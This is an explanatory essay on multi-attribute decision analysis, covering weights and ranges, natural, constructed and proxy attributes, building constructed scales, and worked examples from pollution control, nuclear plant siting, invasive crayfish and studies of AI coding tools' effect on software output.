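# Natural, constructed and proxy attributes, and why proxies get too much weight

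## Objectives, attributes and weights

Decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing between options when the decision maker wants several things that conflict. The analyst writes down what the decision maker wants (the objectives), picks a scale for measuring each one (the attributes), and works out how much a move along one scale is worth compared with a move along another (the weights). Some attributes measure the objective itself. Others, known as proxy attributes, measure something related that is easier to quantify, and people tend to give these too much weight. We can call a weight too large only if we know the right weight, so the ordinary theory of weights comes first.

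### Fundamental and means objectives

Suppose city officials who want to improve the air list their objectives as lower emissions from the power plant, cleaner air downtown, fewer people ill and a low cost. They can sort these by asking why each one matters. Lower emissions matter because they make the air cleaner, and cleaner air matters because fewer people fall ill. If asked why it matters that fewer people fall ill, most officials will say that it just does. Reducing illness is therefore a fundamental objective, one the decision maker cares about for its own sake in the decision at hand. Lower emissions and cleaner air are means objectives, which the city wants only because they help achieve other objectives.

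One means objective can serve four or five fundamental objectives. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for the oil and gas industry, gives the example of a pipeline operator who wants fewer accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage. They also keep the pipeline running for more of the year, which holds down repair costs and brings in revenue. Analysts leave means objectives out of the final scoring because an operator who scored each plan on both accidents and deaths would count the same saved lives twice.

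An objective can be an end in one decision and a means in another, according to a summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, the 1992 book by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. An engineer whose only job is to pick a filter for the smokestack may reasonably treat lower emissions as an end. The city council can't, because it has to compare lowering emissions with other ways to keep people healthy.

It is easy to stop asking too soon. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, people who set air pollution standards have usually worked in parts per million of various pollutants, when asking the people affected would have revealed concerns about health, visibility and jobs. Clean air can matter for reasons other than illness, such as visibility, so a real city would probably end up with a longer list than the one in the example below, which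 has only cost and illness.

### Attributes and the additive model

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defined an attribute as a scale that measures how far an option achieves an objective. If the objective is to limit the harm that a power plant does to fish, the attribute might be the number of fish killed, and 5,000 would be one level of it. For cost, the attribute is dollars. Each attribute also has a range, from the worst to the best level that the analysis considers. The analyst can take the range from the available options, so that the most expensive option sets the worst cost, or can fix it in advance from what seems possible. Either method works, but the range has to be settled before anyone sets a weight, for reasons shown in the arithmetic below.

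Most analyses then combine the attributes by adding. In the notation of Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, slightly simplified, the value of an option is

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score from 0, at the worst end of the range, to 1, at the best end. The weight wᵢ is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. An option therefore scores 0 overall if it has the worst level on every attribute and 1 if it has the best level on every attribute.

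The function vᵢ need not be a straight line. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the fictional example of a crisis call center. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point scale, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, presumably because the center can already answer most incoming calls by then. To draw such a curve, the analyst asks which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then which levels lie halfway in value between that level and each end, and joins the points.

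With three or more attributes, the analyst can add the values of the attributes if the trade-offs among any of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. With only two, the trade-offs must meet a further condition, which they do if the decision maker exchanges one attribute for the other at a constant rate. When outcomes are uncertain, the analyst replaces the value function with a utility function, scaled so that the best option has the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

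When an analyst asks people for a trade-off and they say "it depends", they may mean that the attributes do not simply add, and the Government Analysis Function advises analysts not to dismiss that answer. Smith and Dyer point out that better health is worth more to someone with fifty years left to live than to someone with one, so an analyst who draws separate curves for health and length of life and then sums them can rank the options in the wrong order. As for uncertainty, Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, compared a project that will certainly kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney thought most people would prefer the certain loss of half. A utility function can represent that preference, which is lost if the analyst compares only the average number of dead fish.

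### A city compares pollution controls

The example from here on is a city choosing between pollution controls, and all its numbers are invented. The city has two fundamental objectives, to spend little and to have few people fall ill. It measures cost in millions of dollars, ranging from 0 to 100, and illness in cases, ranging from 0 to 1,000.

After some discussion, the officials agree that they would pay $150 million to go from 1,000 cases to none and that each case counts the same, which works out to $150,000 per case. This is a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defined as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for doing worse on another.

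The weights follow directly. Moving cost across its whole range, from $100 million to nothing, is worth $100 million. Moving illness across its whole range is worth $150 million. The two together come to $250 million, so

- weight of cost = 100 / 250 = 0.4
- weight of illness = 150 / 250 = 0.6

Because every dollar counts the same and so does every case, both value functions are straight lines. An option that costs c million dollars and leaves n cases has the value

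V = 0.4 × (1 − c/100) + 0.6 × (1 − n/1,000)

The $150 million that the officials would pay is above the cost range, which stops at $100 million, but they don't have to imagine an option that expensive. Within the range, the same trade-off makes them indifferent between spending nothing with 1,000 cases and spending $100 million with 333 cases, since both options score 0.4.

Officials often can't or won't put a price on a case of illness, and the standard method then is swing weighting. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is at its worst on everything, here $100 million and 1,000 cases, and asks the officials which single attribute they would move to its best level. These officials would pick illness, so the swing in illness gets 100 points. They then rate the swing in cost against it. If they are consistent with the price they gave earlier, they will say about 67, since $100 million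 is two-thirds of $150 million. Dividing each figure by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 again. When there are more attributes, the Government Analysis Function's guide recommends ranking the swings before rating them, because people's rankings tend to be more consistent than their ratings when they are asked again.

Suppose control A costs $30 million and leaves 400 cases, and control B costs $60 million and leaves 250. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.61 for B, so the city should choose A. Comparing the controls in dollars gives the same result. B costs $30 million more and prevents 150 more cases, which is $0.2 million per extra case, and the city is willing to pay only $0.15 million.

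That check raises the question of why the city needs weights at all. The Government Analysis Function would keep cost out of the weighted sum and compare it with the benefits afterwards, partly so that the result fits with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The choice of method makes no difference for this city, because it has already put a price on a case and could add $0.15 million per case to each control's cost (A comes to $90 million and B to $97.5 million). But many objectives have no agreed price, and in practice people often set the weights directly. Keeping cost in the sum lets them convert any set of weights into dollars per case and see whether anyone would endorse the result.

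### A weight belongs to a range

Suppose the officials look again at their list and find that no control on it leaves more than 500 cases. They shorten the illness range to run from 0 to 500. A case is still worth $0.15 million, so the whole range is now worth $75 million, and the weights become

- weight of cost = 100 / 175 = 0.57
- weight of illness = 75 / 175 = 0.43

Illness used to have the larger weight and now has the smaller one, although nobody at city hall has changed their mind about illness. Its weight fell because a weight measures the value of moving across an attribute's whole range, and the range for illness is now half as long.

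The recommendation is also still A, although the scores are different because 400 cases is now close to the bad end of the scale. The officials make a mistake if they shorten the range but keep the old weights, perhaps because they agreed at an earlier meeting that "illness is 60 percent."

| | Cost | Cases | Range 0 to 1,000, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Range 0 to 500, weights 0.57 and 0.43 | Range 0 to 500, old weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
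|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | $30 million | 400 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Control B | $60 million | 250 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

B wins in the last column because the old weights put too high a price on a case when applied to the new range. Dividing each weight by the length of its range gives the value of a single unit. One case is worth 0.6/500 = 0.0012 and one million dollars is worth 0.4/100 = 0.004, so the weights price a case at $0.3 million. That is double what the officials said they would pay, and it is enough to make B's extra $30 million seem worth spending. The same calculation works for any pair of weights when both value functions are straight lines.

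This is why "which matters more, health or money?" is a poor question for setting weights. Nearly everyone will say health, but the answer leaves out how much health and how much money. Someone can sensibly refuse to spend $100 million to prevent ten cases and still agree to spend $1 million to prevent five hundred. The Government Analysis Function says that weights based on the names of the attributes are not valid. Its example is safety, which people weight very highly because it is safety, even where the worst and best levels under consideration are nearly the same. The guide calls this a common mistake among inexperienced practitioners. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, likewise report that many analysts who don't know the mathematics set weights by importance alone. Neither source gives figures for how often this happens, so the evidence is the testimony of people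 who train and review analysts, though there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

Importance still enters the calculation. The $0.15 million the officials would pay to prevent a case reflects how much they care about illness. If they cared twice as much, the illness range would be worth twice as many dollars and its weight would rise. A weight depends on both the worth of a unit and the number of units in the range.

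The example so far has assumed that somebody knows how many cases each control will leave, but in practice that is the hardest number to get. Keeney's 1976 paper calls the tool for producing such numbers an impact model. It describes one for air pollution, in which the analyst models how each option changes the sources and amounts of pollution, combines that with weather patterns to get concentrations in the air, and then "perhaps" goes on to the effects on human health. Every step adds uncertainty, and a city with a small staff and a deadline may never get to the health effects. Each control's emissions, however, are easy to read off its technical specifications.

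## Choosing between a natural, a constructed and a proxy attribute

The city's officials could more easily score each control by the tons of pollutant emitted under it than by the cases of illness that remain. Tons would then be a proxy attribute, related to illness but not a measure of it. *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study* (Baecher, 1975) gives nearly the same example, using the concentration of a pollutant in place of the rate of illness.

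A natural attribute is a scale in general use that measures the objective directly, such as cases of illness or dollars for cost. When an objective has no such scale, the analyst has to write one. This constructed attribute also measures the objective directly, but its levels are described for the particular decision. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, describe a company that was choosing a site for a factory in Brazil and wanted skilled workers nearby. Its scale ran from a region full of workers with experience in similar plants down to a site where the company would have to train every new employee. Keeney reproduces a scale for chemical spills that starts at no effect, passes through bad smells, damaged leaves and dead animals, and ends with land on which nothing will grow again.

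The factory's owners also worried about planning permission, which they measured by the number of months the authorities would need to process the application. This is a proxy for whether they would get permission, and an authority would score well on it even if it refused every application within a month.

The three types took shape in the 1970s, partly at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. In 1975 the institute circulated *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), the manuscript of a book published in 1976. Baecher, summarizing discussions at the same institute, listed natural, proxy and "subjective" attributes, and used subjective ones only when no proxy could be found. *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) has separate sections on developing constructed attributes and on using proxies.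 *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) added five properties that an attribute should have and a decision model for choosing a type. The order of preference has also changed, and Franco and Montibeller advise analysts to try a direct measure, natural or constructed, before using a proxy.

### Borderline cases

The same scale can be natural for one objective and a proxy for another. Baecher gives the amount of heat released as the natural attribute for "minimize waste heat dispersed into receiving waters." But almost everyone who minds warm water minds it because of its effect on fish, and for them heat is a proxy. Baecher therefore uses a separate term, "basic attribute," for a natural attribute of a basic objective. A proxy can also become a natural attribute when the objective changes. If the company is sure of getting planning permission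 and minds only the delay, the months of waiting measure its objective directly.

An attribute measured in familiar units, such as tons, miles or degrees, looks natural even when it is a proxy for something else.

Constructed scales can also become familiar. In the early 1950s the anesthesiologist Virginia Apgar devised a score for the condition of newborn babies, which gives 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color. Staff who have used it for years know what a baby with a score of 4 looks like without looking up the definitions. We might as well call such a scale natural, though the label matters little because the scale measured the baby's condition directly from the start. A proxy remains indirect however familiar it becomes, so an official who has worked with parts per million for thirty years still has to infer how many people are sick.

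### Five properties of a good attribute

Keeney and Gregory say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Franco and Montibeller briefly define each of these properties.

An attribute is unambiguous if there is a clear relationship between an option's effects and the level that describes them. Suppose the city rates health effects as "minor," "moderate" or "serious" without defining those terms. One official might call 400 cases moderate and another might call them serious, so control A's score would depend on who filled in the form. Numbers tend to be less ambiguous than words, but they need definitions too. An analyst who counts every asthma attack as a case will report a far higher total than one who counts only hospital admissions.

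A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of consequences that the options could have. The number of salmon killed misses part of the harm, because a loss of 1,000 fish counts the same whether the stream holds 1,000 or 50,000. The smaller stream would lose all its salmon, and Keeney adds that the fish in each stream have a slightly different ancestry. The percentage killed has the opposite fault, because losing half of 200 fish counts the same as losing half of 50,000. In the siting study that Keeney describes, the analysts used both the percentage killed and the size of the population for streams with fewer than 100,000 salmon. For larger streams, where a plant could hardly kill half the fish, they used the number killed.

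A direct attribute describes the consequences themselves as far as possible. Emissions are not a direct attribute, because a ton released upwind of a school gets the same score as a ton released out at sea. If the city uses emissions to choose between plants in different places, it may clean up the wrong one.

An attribute is operational if the analyst can get the information in practice and people can use it to make value trade-offs. The number of cases of illness is not operational if nobody can forecast it. Analysts sometimes respond by removing the objective, which Franco and Montibeller mention as one reason a list of objectives gets shorter. In the city, that would leave cost as the only attribute, and the cheapest control would rank first.

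The last property is that the people deciding can understand the attribute and explain it to others. For damage to an ecosystem, Baecher considered a measure of diversity known as Shannon's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all the animals that belong to group i. With two species in equal numbers, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one of them grows to 90 percent of the total, H falls to 0.33. Few officials could say what they would pay to prevent that fall, and Baecher, who still recommended trying the measure, warned that such indices may mean nothing to a decision maker. People who don't understand a scale are also unlikely to notice what it misses. Since the formula uses only shares, a disaster that killed half the animals of every species would leave H exactly where it was.

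Emissions do well on most of these tests. Everyone knows what a ton is, the range is easy to establish, and the numbers are in the specifications. But like most proxies, emissions are an indirect measure. Analysts usually accept this because the proxy is operational. Baecher makes the same point about pollutant concentration, which is used in place of illness simply because it is easy to measure.

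But a proxy usually meets only half of the operational requirement. The information is available, but the value trade-off is harder to make. To say how many dollars it is worth to avoid a ton, an official has to guess how many people a ton makes ill and multiply that by the value of preventing a case. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) reports that Keeney and Raiffa objected in their 1976 book that judging proxies requires complex inferences. Because the city couldn't afford to build an impact model, each official now relies on a rough mental version that nobody else can check.

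Values set on a proxy, such as radiation dose, also need revising when the science changes, while values set on illness itself can stay the same. Baecher points out that national dose limits changed as scientists learned more about radiation's effects, and doubts that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much.

### An order for choosing

Franco and Montibeller, who refer readers to Keeney and Gregory's decision model, recommend trying a natural attribute first. People already know the unit, outsiders can check the figures and nobody has to write definitions. The attribute must also give the decision makers a clear way to assess the options, however. The number of salmon killed is a natural attribute, but it doesn't meet that condition by itself.

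If no natural attribute will do, the next choice is a constructed one. Writing the levels takes work and placing each option on them takes judgment, but the levels describe what people care about. One scale can also combine several effects, as the spill scale does with smells, leaves and animals.

Sometimes a single scale won't work because the effects don't rise and fall together. A spill that smells terrible but kills nothing is hard to place on the same scale as an odorless one that kills all the small animals. The analyst can split the objective and measure each part directly. The city might split harm to health into deaths, hospital stays and days off work, and use the count of each as a natural attribute. But each part needs its own weight, and Franco and Montibeller warn against splitting too far.

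A proxy is the last option to consider. It is easiest to justify when it relates to the objective in the same way for every option. If all the controls would go on the same smokestack, and each ton it emits causes about the same amount of illness, ranking the controls by tons gives the same order as ranking them by cases. The officials would still need to know how much illness a ton causes to weigh tons against dollars.

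This order is professional advice, and it handles some difficulties better than others. A constructed scale helps when an objective has no unit. The city already has a unit, cases of illness, but no forecast of them. A scale from "healthy town" to "severe outbreak" wouldn't supply one, because somebody would still have to predict where each control falls on it. The city therefore has to choose between a proxy and a rough forecast of cases, perhaps from a doctor willing to give a range.

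### Deaths or years of life

Even a natural attribute that measures the right objective involves a value judgment. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of minimizing loss of life. If the analyst counts deaths, saving a ten-year-old is worth the same as saving an eighty-year-old. Saving the child is worth eleven times as much if the analyst counts expected years of life lost, because the child would lose 66 years and the older person 6.

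Choosing to count deaths or years of life lost can reverse a decision. Suppose one program would save ten eighty-year-olds and another, at the same cost, two ten-year-olds. The first prevents more deaths, ten against two, but the second saves more years of life, 132 against 60. Both scales are in general use and measure loss of life directly, so the rules about types of attribute can't determine which to use. Somebody has to decide whether a child's death is worse than an old person's, and by how much.

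Choosing an attribute for radiation exposure also involves a value judgment. Baecher distinguishes the highest dose any member of the public receives from the total dose across the population. A reactor beside a remote village might give a few families a high dose and everyone else none, so the total would be low but the maximum high. Baecher connects the maximum with equity and the total with efficiency, so an analyst who picks one measure is favoring one of these values, even without saying so.

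Baecher thought that the choice of goals, attributes and model largely settles the conclusion in advance, but conceded that this "somewhat overstates the point." The concession seems right, since one control may be better than another on every reasonable scale. Still, Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) note in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* that analysts have to come up with the attributes for every problem. Other analysts could have come up with a different set. Repeating the analysis with a rival attribute takes little work, and if the recommendation changes, the analysts should tell the officials before they vote.

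### Four proxies for a nuclear plant

Gros (1975), in *Power Plant Siting*, studied where to put 1,000-megawatt nuclear units along the New England coast. The groups with a stake were the electric utilities, regulators, environmentalists and local communities. Gros interviewed one well-informed observer for each group and used the answers to build utility functions over four attributes, all of which Keeney (1976) calls proxies.

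As a proxy for the danger from radiation, Gros used the number of people living within fifteen miles multiplied by the number of units at the site. Gros reasoned that both the normal level of radiation and the chance of an accident rise roughly in proportion to the number of units. The fifteen miles came from a widely distributed report on nuclear accidents, which gave it as the greatest distance at which an accident could kill. Four units with 50,000 people nearby therefore score 200,000, the same as two units with 100,000. Someone living one mile away counts the same as someone fourteen miles away, and someone sixteen miles away doesn't count at all. Gros acknowledged that people close to a plant would suffer more, but defended the figure as a way to compare how densely populated the sites were. It does that reasonably well, but it would be no lower for a reactor with a much safer design.

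Another was the temperature of the water at the end of the discharge pipe. Gros chose it because the people monitoring coastal sites already measured it. It seems to have stood for harm to marine life. Menhaden, which Gros describes as the most economically important endangered fish in those waters, are safe below 88°F and die above 90°F, and the shape of the environmentalists' curve for temperature matched those limits. In effect, the curve included a small model of how heat affects fish. If biologists had found that menhaden could survive at 93°F, the curve would have been wrong, even though the environmentalists would have cared about fish as much as before. The temperature in the pipe also leaves out how much hot water is discharged and how quickly the sea carries the heat away.

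The cost attribute was the percentage, from 0 to 30, by which a plant cost more than the cheapest possible design. Keeney's label seems too strict, since anyone who knows the price of the cheapest design can convert the percentage into dollars.

The number of units at a site is the hardest to interpret. Gros describes it as capacity and doesn't tie it to a single concern. Elsewhere Gros mentions that a plant brings a town tax revenue and jobs, spoils the view and may interfere with fishing and lobster trapping. A local official and an environmentalist could both have given sensible answers about the number of units while thinking of different consequences. The number is also a factor in the radiation measure, so an observer who had radiation in mind when judging the number of units would have counted the same danger twice.

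### From lines of code to software that people use

Discharge temperature is one point on the causal chain from the reactor to the fish. Two studies of programmers who use AI tools show how much the choice of a point on such a chain can matter.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before they are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and found that it reached the target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Their size suggests that programmers weren't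 simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Programmers also did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before.

The burden fell on code reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure either change. He and colleagues call the count only a proxy for productivity, and the records they used, from the company's code repositories and AI tools, don't show what its customers gained.

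Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured more of the chain. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
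|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Excluding agents that work alone, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 140 percent, far more than the 30 percent rise in releases. The usual summary puts the rise in commits at 180 percent, but that figure includes those agents, which makes the comparison with releases a little unfair. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

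Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the tools' output and the human effort that follows. With an elasticity that low, extra code adds little unless people also spend more time on the later steps.

At the end of the chain, the researchers looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. Use is also a proxy here, since the researchers inferred it from downloads and ratings, neither of which measures how much an app benefits its user.

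These results don't apply directly to the company whose pull requests doubled, because it sells software to other businesses. App stores mostly leave out that part of the market, and the company's customers may have gained more than users of public apps did. But if the company values its software for what customers do with it, the extra pull requests matter only to the extent that they reach customers, and counting pull requests doesn't measure that.

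## Building a constructed scale

Installing a pollution control also means months of construction, and the officials in the example city want to disturb the people living around the plant as little as possible. That objective has no natural attribute. The number of working days would be a proxy, since a day of pile driving disturbs residents far more than a day of welding indoors. To measure the disruption directly, someone has to construct a scale.

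### The procedure

The analyst starts by listing the effects that the objective covers. For disruption, these might be noise, lost sleep, heavy traffic and having to leave home. The analyst can leave out an effect that is small, unlikely or nearly the same for every option. Keeney and Nair (1976), in *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*, used these three tests to cut about thirty possible objectives to six. The tests work just as well for the effects within one scale. Two ecologists on that team wrote a scale for biological damage at each site, based on native forest or sagebrush, the habitat of rare or endangered species, and productive wetlands.

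Next the analyst chooses the levels that matter to the decision, starting with the best and worst that any option could plausibly reach. The ecologists used nine levels, numbered 0 to 8. Each describes the loss of a square mile of land, and the main difference between levels is what was on that land. At level 0 it is all farmed or built up, at level 6 it is mature second-growth forest, and at level 8 it is virgin forest. Levels 6 and 8 can also stand for losing half or all of the local wetlands. The city needs only four levels, because its officials care mostly about whether people can sleep and whether they can stay in their homes.

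The descriptions should let two assessors with the same facts choose the same level. A noise scale, for example, should give the number of noisy nights at each level instead of using terms like "moderate noise".

Then the analyst tests the descriptions on real cases. Suppose the first draft put "daytime noise only" at level 1 and "at least twenty noisy nights" at level 2. A water main repair that kept people awake for eight nights last year would fit neither. The analyst could move the threshold or let assessors place a case between two levels. Keeney and Nair took the second approach, asking for the probability that a site's impact would fall between each pair of neighboring levels.

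Other people can find gaps too. Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, interviewed six experts about restoring a Swiss river and showed each one the attributes the others considered essential. For the survey in *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany*, Mühlbacher, Sadler and Fischer (2026) developed their attributes through literature reviews, ten interviews and a workshop with six experts. They still dropped one, spending by health insurers, after people in a trial run gave it little attention.

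Finally, the officials value each level. They give no disruption 0 points of harm and the worst level 100, then score the levels in between by comparing the increases in harm from one level to the next.

| Level | What residents experience | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No noise or traffic beyond the plant's usual | 0 |
| 1 | Extra noise or traffic, with fewer than five nights of work loud enough to hear indoors | 10 |
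| 2 | Five or more such nights, but no block has to move out | 60 |
| 3 | At least one whole block has to move out for a time | 100 |

These values imply that going from level 1 to level 2 is five times as bad as going from 0 to 1, and somewhat worse than going from 2 to 3. If the officials disagree when the analyst points this out, they should change the numbers.

An engineer who has read the construction plans should place each option on the scale, and the officials should value the scale's levels. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* likewise lists measuring how an option performs and scoring that performance as separate steps. Analysts often merge the two steps, which causes the error in the arithmetic further on.

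### A published scale

In November 2012 people found marmorkrebs, a crayfish that reproduces by cloning, in Swedish waters. It can bring disease and compete with native crayfish that are already under threat. The authorities considered six responses, from doing nothing to draining the water and using a biocide. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, later analyzed the choice with four constructed scales, covering harm to living things, how long the harm lasts, feasibility and cost. The scale for harm, slightly condensed, was:

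| Level | Short label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No impact | No negative effects |
| 3 | Minor impact on some | Some species suffer but their populations stay viable, and the crayfish is gone |
| 2 | Major impact on some | Some species suffer, or most do but their populations stay viable, and the crayfish is gone |
| 1 | Major impact on most | Most species suffer, or the crayfish is still there |

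Sahlin and colleagues had to decide what makes harm serious, and chose the viability of populations. They put a surviving crayfish at the worst level, whatever else happens. They also moved the duration of harm to a separate scale, with cutoffs at one month and one year. An expert with more than thirty years' experience managing crayfish had some say in the levels and assigned each response to one. When the expert made trade-offs, the software displayed short descriptions instead of numbers, which is good practice.

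### How scales fail

The scale for harm is better than most, but "some species suffer" fits both level 3 and level 2. The labels "minor" and "major" suggest that at level 2 some populations are no longer viable, though the description leaves that out. An analyst can detect this kind of ambiguity by having two people score the same case separately. If they agree about the facts but choose different levels, the problem is in the wording.

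Numbers don't always make a scale's levels clear. Mühlbacher and colleagues gave all 31 of their descriptive attributes the same five levels, from 0 to 100 percent of a goal. Uniform levels are easy to compare, but two people could picture quite different things at 50 percent of a goal, even though each attribute had a written description and an icon.

Another common fault is a level that combines outcomes that can occur separately. Level 1 of the crayfish scale covers both water in which most species suffer and water in which the crayfish survives but has harmed nothing yet. If a biocide failed to kill the crayfish, the harm score would therefore be the same however much the biocide damaged everything else. The sign of this fault is that people strongly prefer one of two outcomes at the same level. Splitting the scale solves the problem but requires another weight.

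A scale can also miss differences between the options. The best level for cost ran from nothing to 50,000 kronor, so catching crayfish by fishing scored the same as doing nothing. The two also had the same scores on the other three scales. The experts gave fishing a 5 to 25 percent chance of eradicating the crayfish and doing nothing no chance, so fishing had to rank higher. Sahlin and colleagues concluded that fishing would have been the better choice. They may well be right, since cost had a weight of at most 4 percent, but leaving cost in kronor, its natural unit, would have kept the difference between the two options.

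When most options land on the same level, the scale may be too coarse or the attribute may not be relevant to the choice. Calle, Elez and colleagues (2025), in *Value contribution of trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab*, gave a drug combination for advanced bowel cancer a value of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. More than half of that came from criteria whose scores are the same for every treatment, such as how common the cancer is. With only the criteria that compare treatments, the value was 0.43.

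### Treating level numbers as values

The level numbers on a constructed scale rank outcomes but don't show how far apart they are. Adding or averaging the numbers assumes that every step is worth the same.

Suppose three contractors bid to install the same control, so only cost and disruption differ. The officials would pay $20 million to go from the worst level of disruption to none, which makes each point of harm worth $0.2 million. An analyst taking a shortcut uses the level numbers instead, so level 1 counts as a third of the worst harm and level 2 as two-thirds. The totals below are in millions of dollars, and the lowest is best.

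| Contractor | Cost | Disruption | Total with the officials' values | Total with level numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | Level 2 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 30 + 13.3 = 43.3 |
| Y | 38 | Level 1 | 38 + 2 = 40 | 38 + 6.7 = 44.7 |
| Z | 43 | Level 0 | 43 + 0 = 43 | 43 + 0 = 43 |

The order is Y, X, Z with the officials' values, but using level numbers reverses it to Z, X, Y. Contractor Z charges $5 million more than Y and would expose residents to fewer daytime trucks. The officials think that reduction is worth $2 million, but the level numbers imply a value of $6.7 million.

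The numbers also depend on how many levels the analyst happened to write. If somebody split level 1 into light and heavy traffic, the scale would run from 0 to 4, and noisy nights would count as three-quarters of the worst harm instead of two-thirds, even though they were no noisier.

Game (2013), in *Steps to Better Metrology*, found the same problem in planning tools used by the conservation organization The Nature Conservancy. The tools scored habitats as very good (4), good (3.5), fair (2.5) or poor (1) on three measures and averaged the scores. A habitat with three "fair" ratings totals 7.5 and ranks below one with two "good" and one "poor", which totals 8. If "good" were worth 3, the second habitat would total 7 and rank lower. Game recommends finer scales, such as 0 to 100, that preserve the size of the steps between ratings, and suggests checking whether everyone would agree that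 a 4 is twice as good as a 2. That check is stricter than adding scores requires. The additive model needs only equal differences to have equal value, so going from 1 to 2 must be worth as much as going from 3 to 4.

Sahlin and colleagues used their level numbers directly as utilities. To set the weight for harm, they had their expert judge only the step between levels 1 and 2, and gave the other two steps the same value. They allowed for a range of weights and probabilities but kept the steps equal. Calle and colleagues had experts score the cancer treatment against each alternative from −5 to 5. They divided each score by 5 and multiplied it by the relevant weight, so a 4 counted for twice as much as a 2. Equal steps may be right in either case, but someone has to check whether they are.

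### What reviews of practice have found

Keeney and Gregory complained in 2005 that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. Reviews of health technology assessment, which judges whether drugs, devices and health programs are worth adopting, suggest this was still true more than a decade later. Oliveira, Mataloto and Kanavos (2019), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, reviewed 129 papers, 46 of which applied a model to real technologies. Only 39 percent of the 46 fully met their standard for attributes, and 24 percent fully met their standard for value functions. Eighteen either gave no information about how they valued performance or seem to have skipped that step.

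These figures may be somewhat too harsh. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have done the work without reporting it. Their standard for attributes also required a table of how each option performs, so a study with good attributes but no table would have failed. Still, it is hard to believe that many of the eighteen valued their levels carefully without reporting it.

The field has not settled on a method either. Su, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis*, counted 11 scoring techniques in 82 articles on the value of drugs, from 3-point scales to values between 0 and 100. The most common was direct rating (18 articles), in which experts typically look at the evidence and give a score. Frequency is a poor guide to quality in a field where so many studies skip the valuation, though Su and colleagues treat the most frequent techniques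 as the most important.

The river experts in Langhans and Lienert's study had more time, with interviews of two to five hours each. Of the 74 continuous value functions they gave, 81 percent were not straight lines. For the nase, a river fish, they valued the first 300 adults as much as the next 1,700, because a population needs at least some individuals to survive. In 37 of 49 cases, the experts also preferred a formula that penalizes a river for doing well on some objectives and badly on others to simple adding.

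So simplified models don't match what these experts think, but Langhans and Lienert didn't test whether the simplifications would change which project ranks first. They report that in two other studies, on water infrastructure and hospital wastewater, most value functions were also curved, yet straight lines would have left most of the rankings much the same. They estimate that a full analysis would add about 100,000 Swiss francs, or 20 percent, to the cost of a 500,000-franc river project, and roughly 180,000 to 350,000 francs, or only 3 to 6 percent, to that of a more complex 6-million-franc project.

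That defense of straight lines is fair for an attribute such as the number of fish, where the line follows a real quantity. It is weaker for level numbers, because whoever wrote the scale chose their spacing, and because valuing four levels takes an afternoon at most.

### The charge of subjectivity

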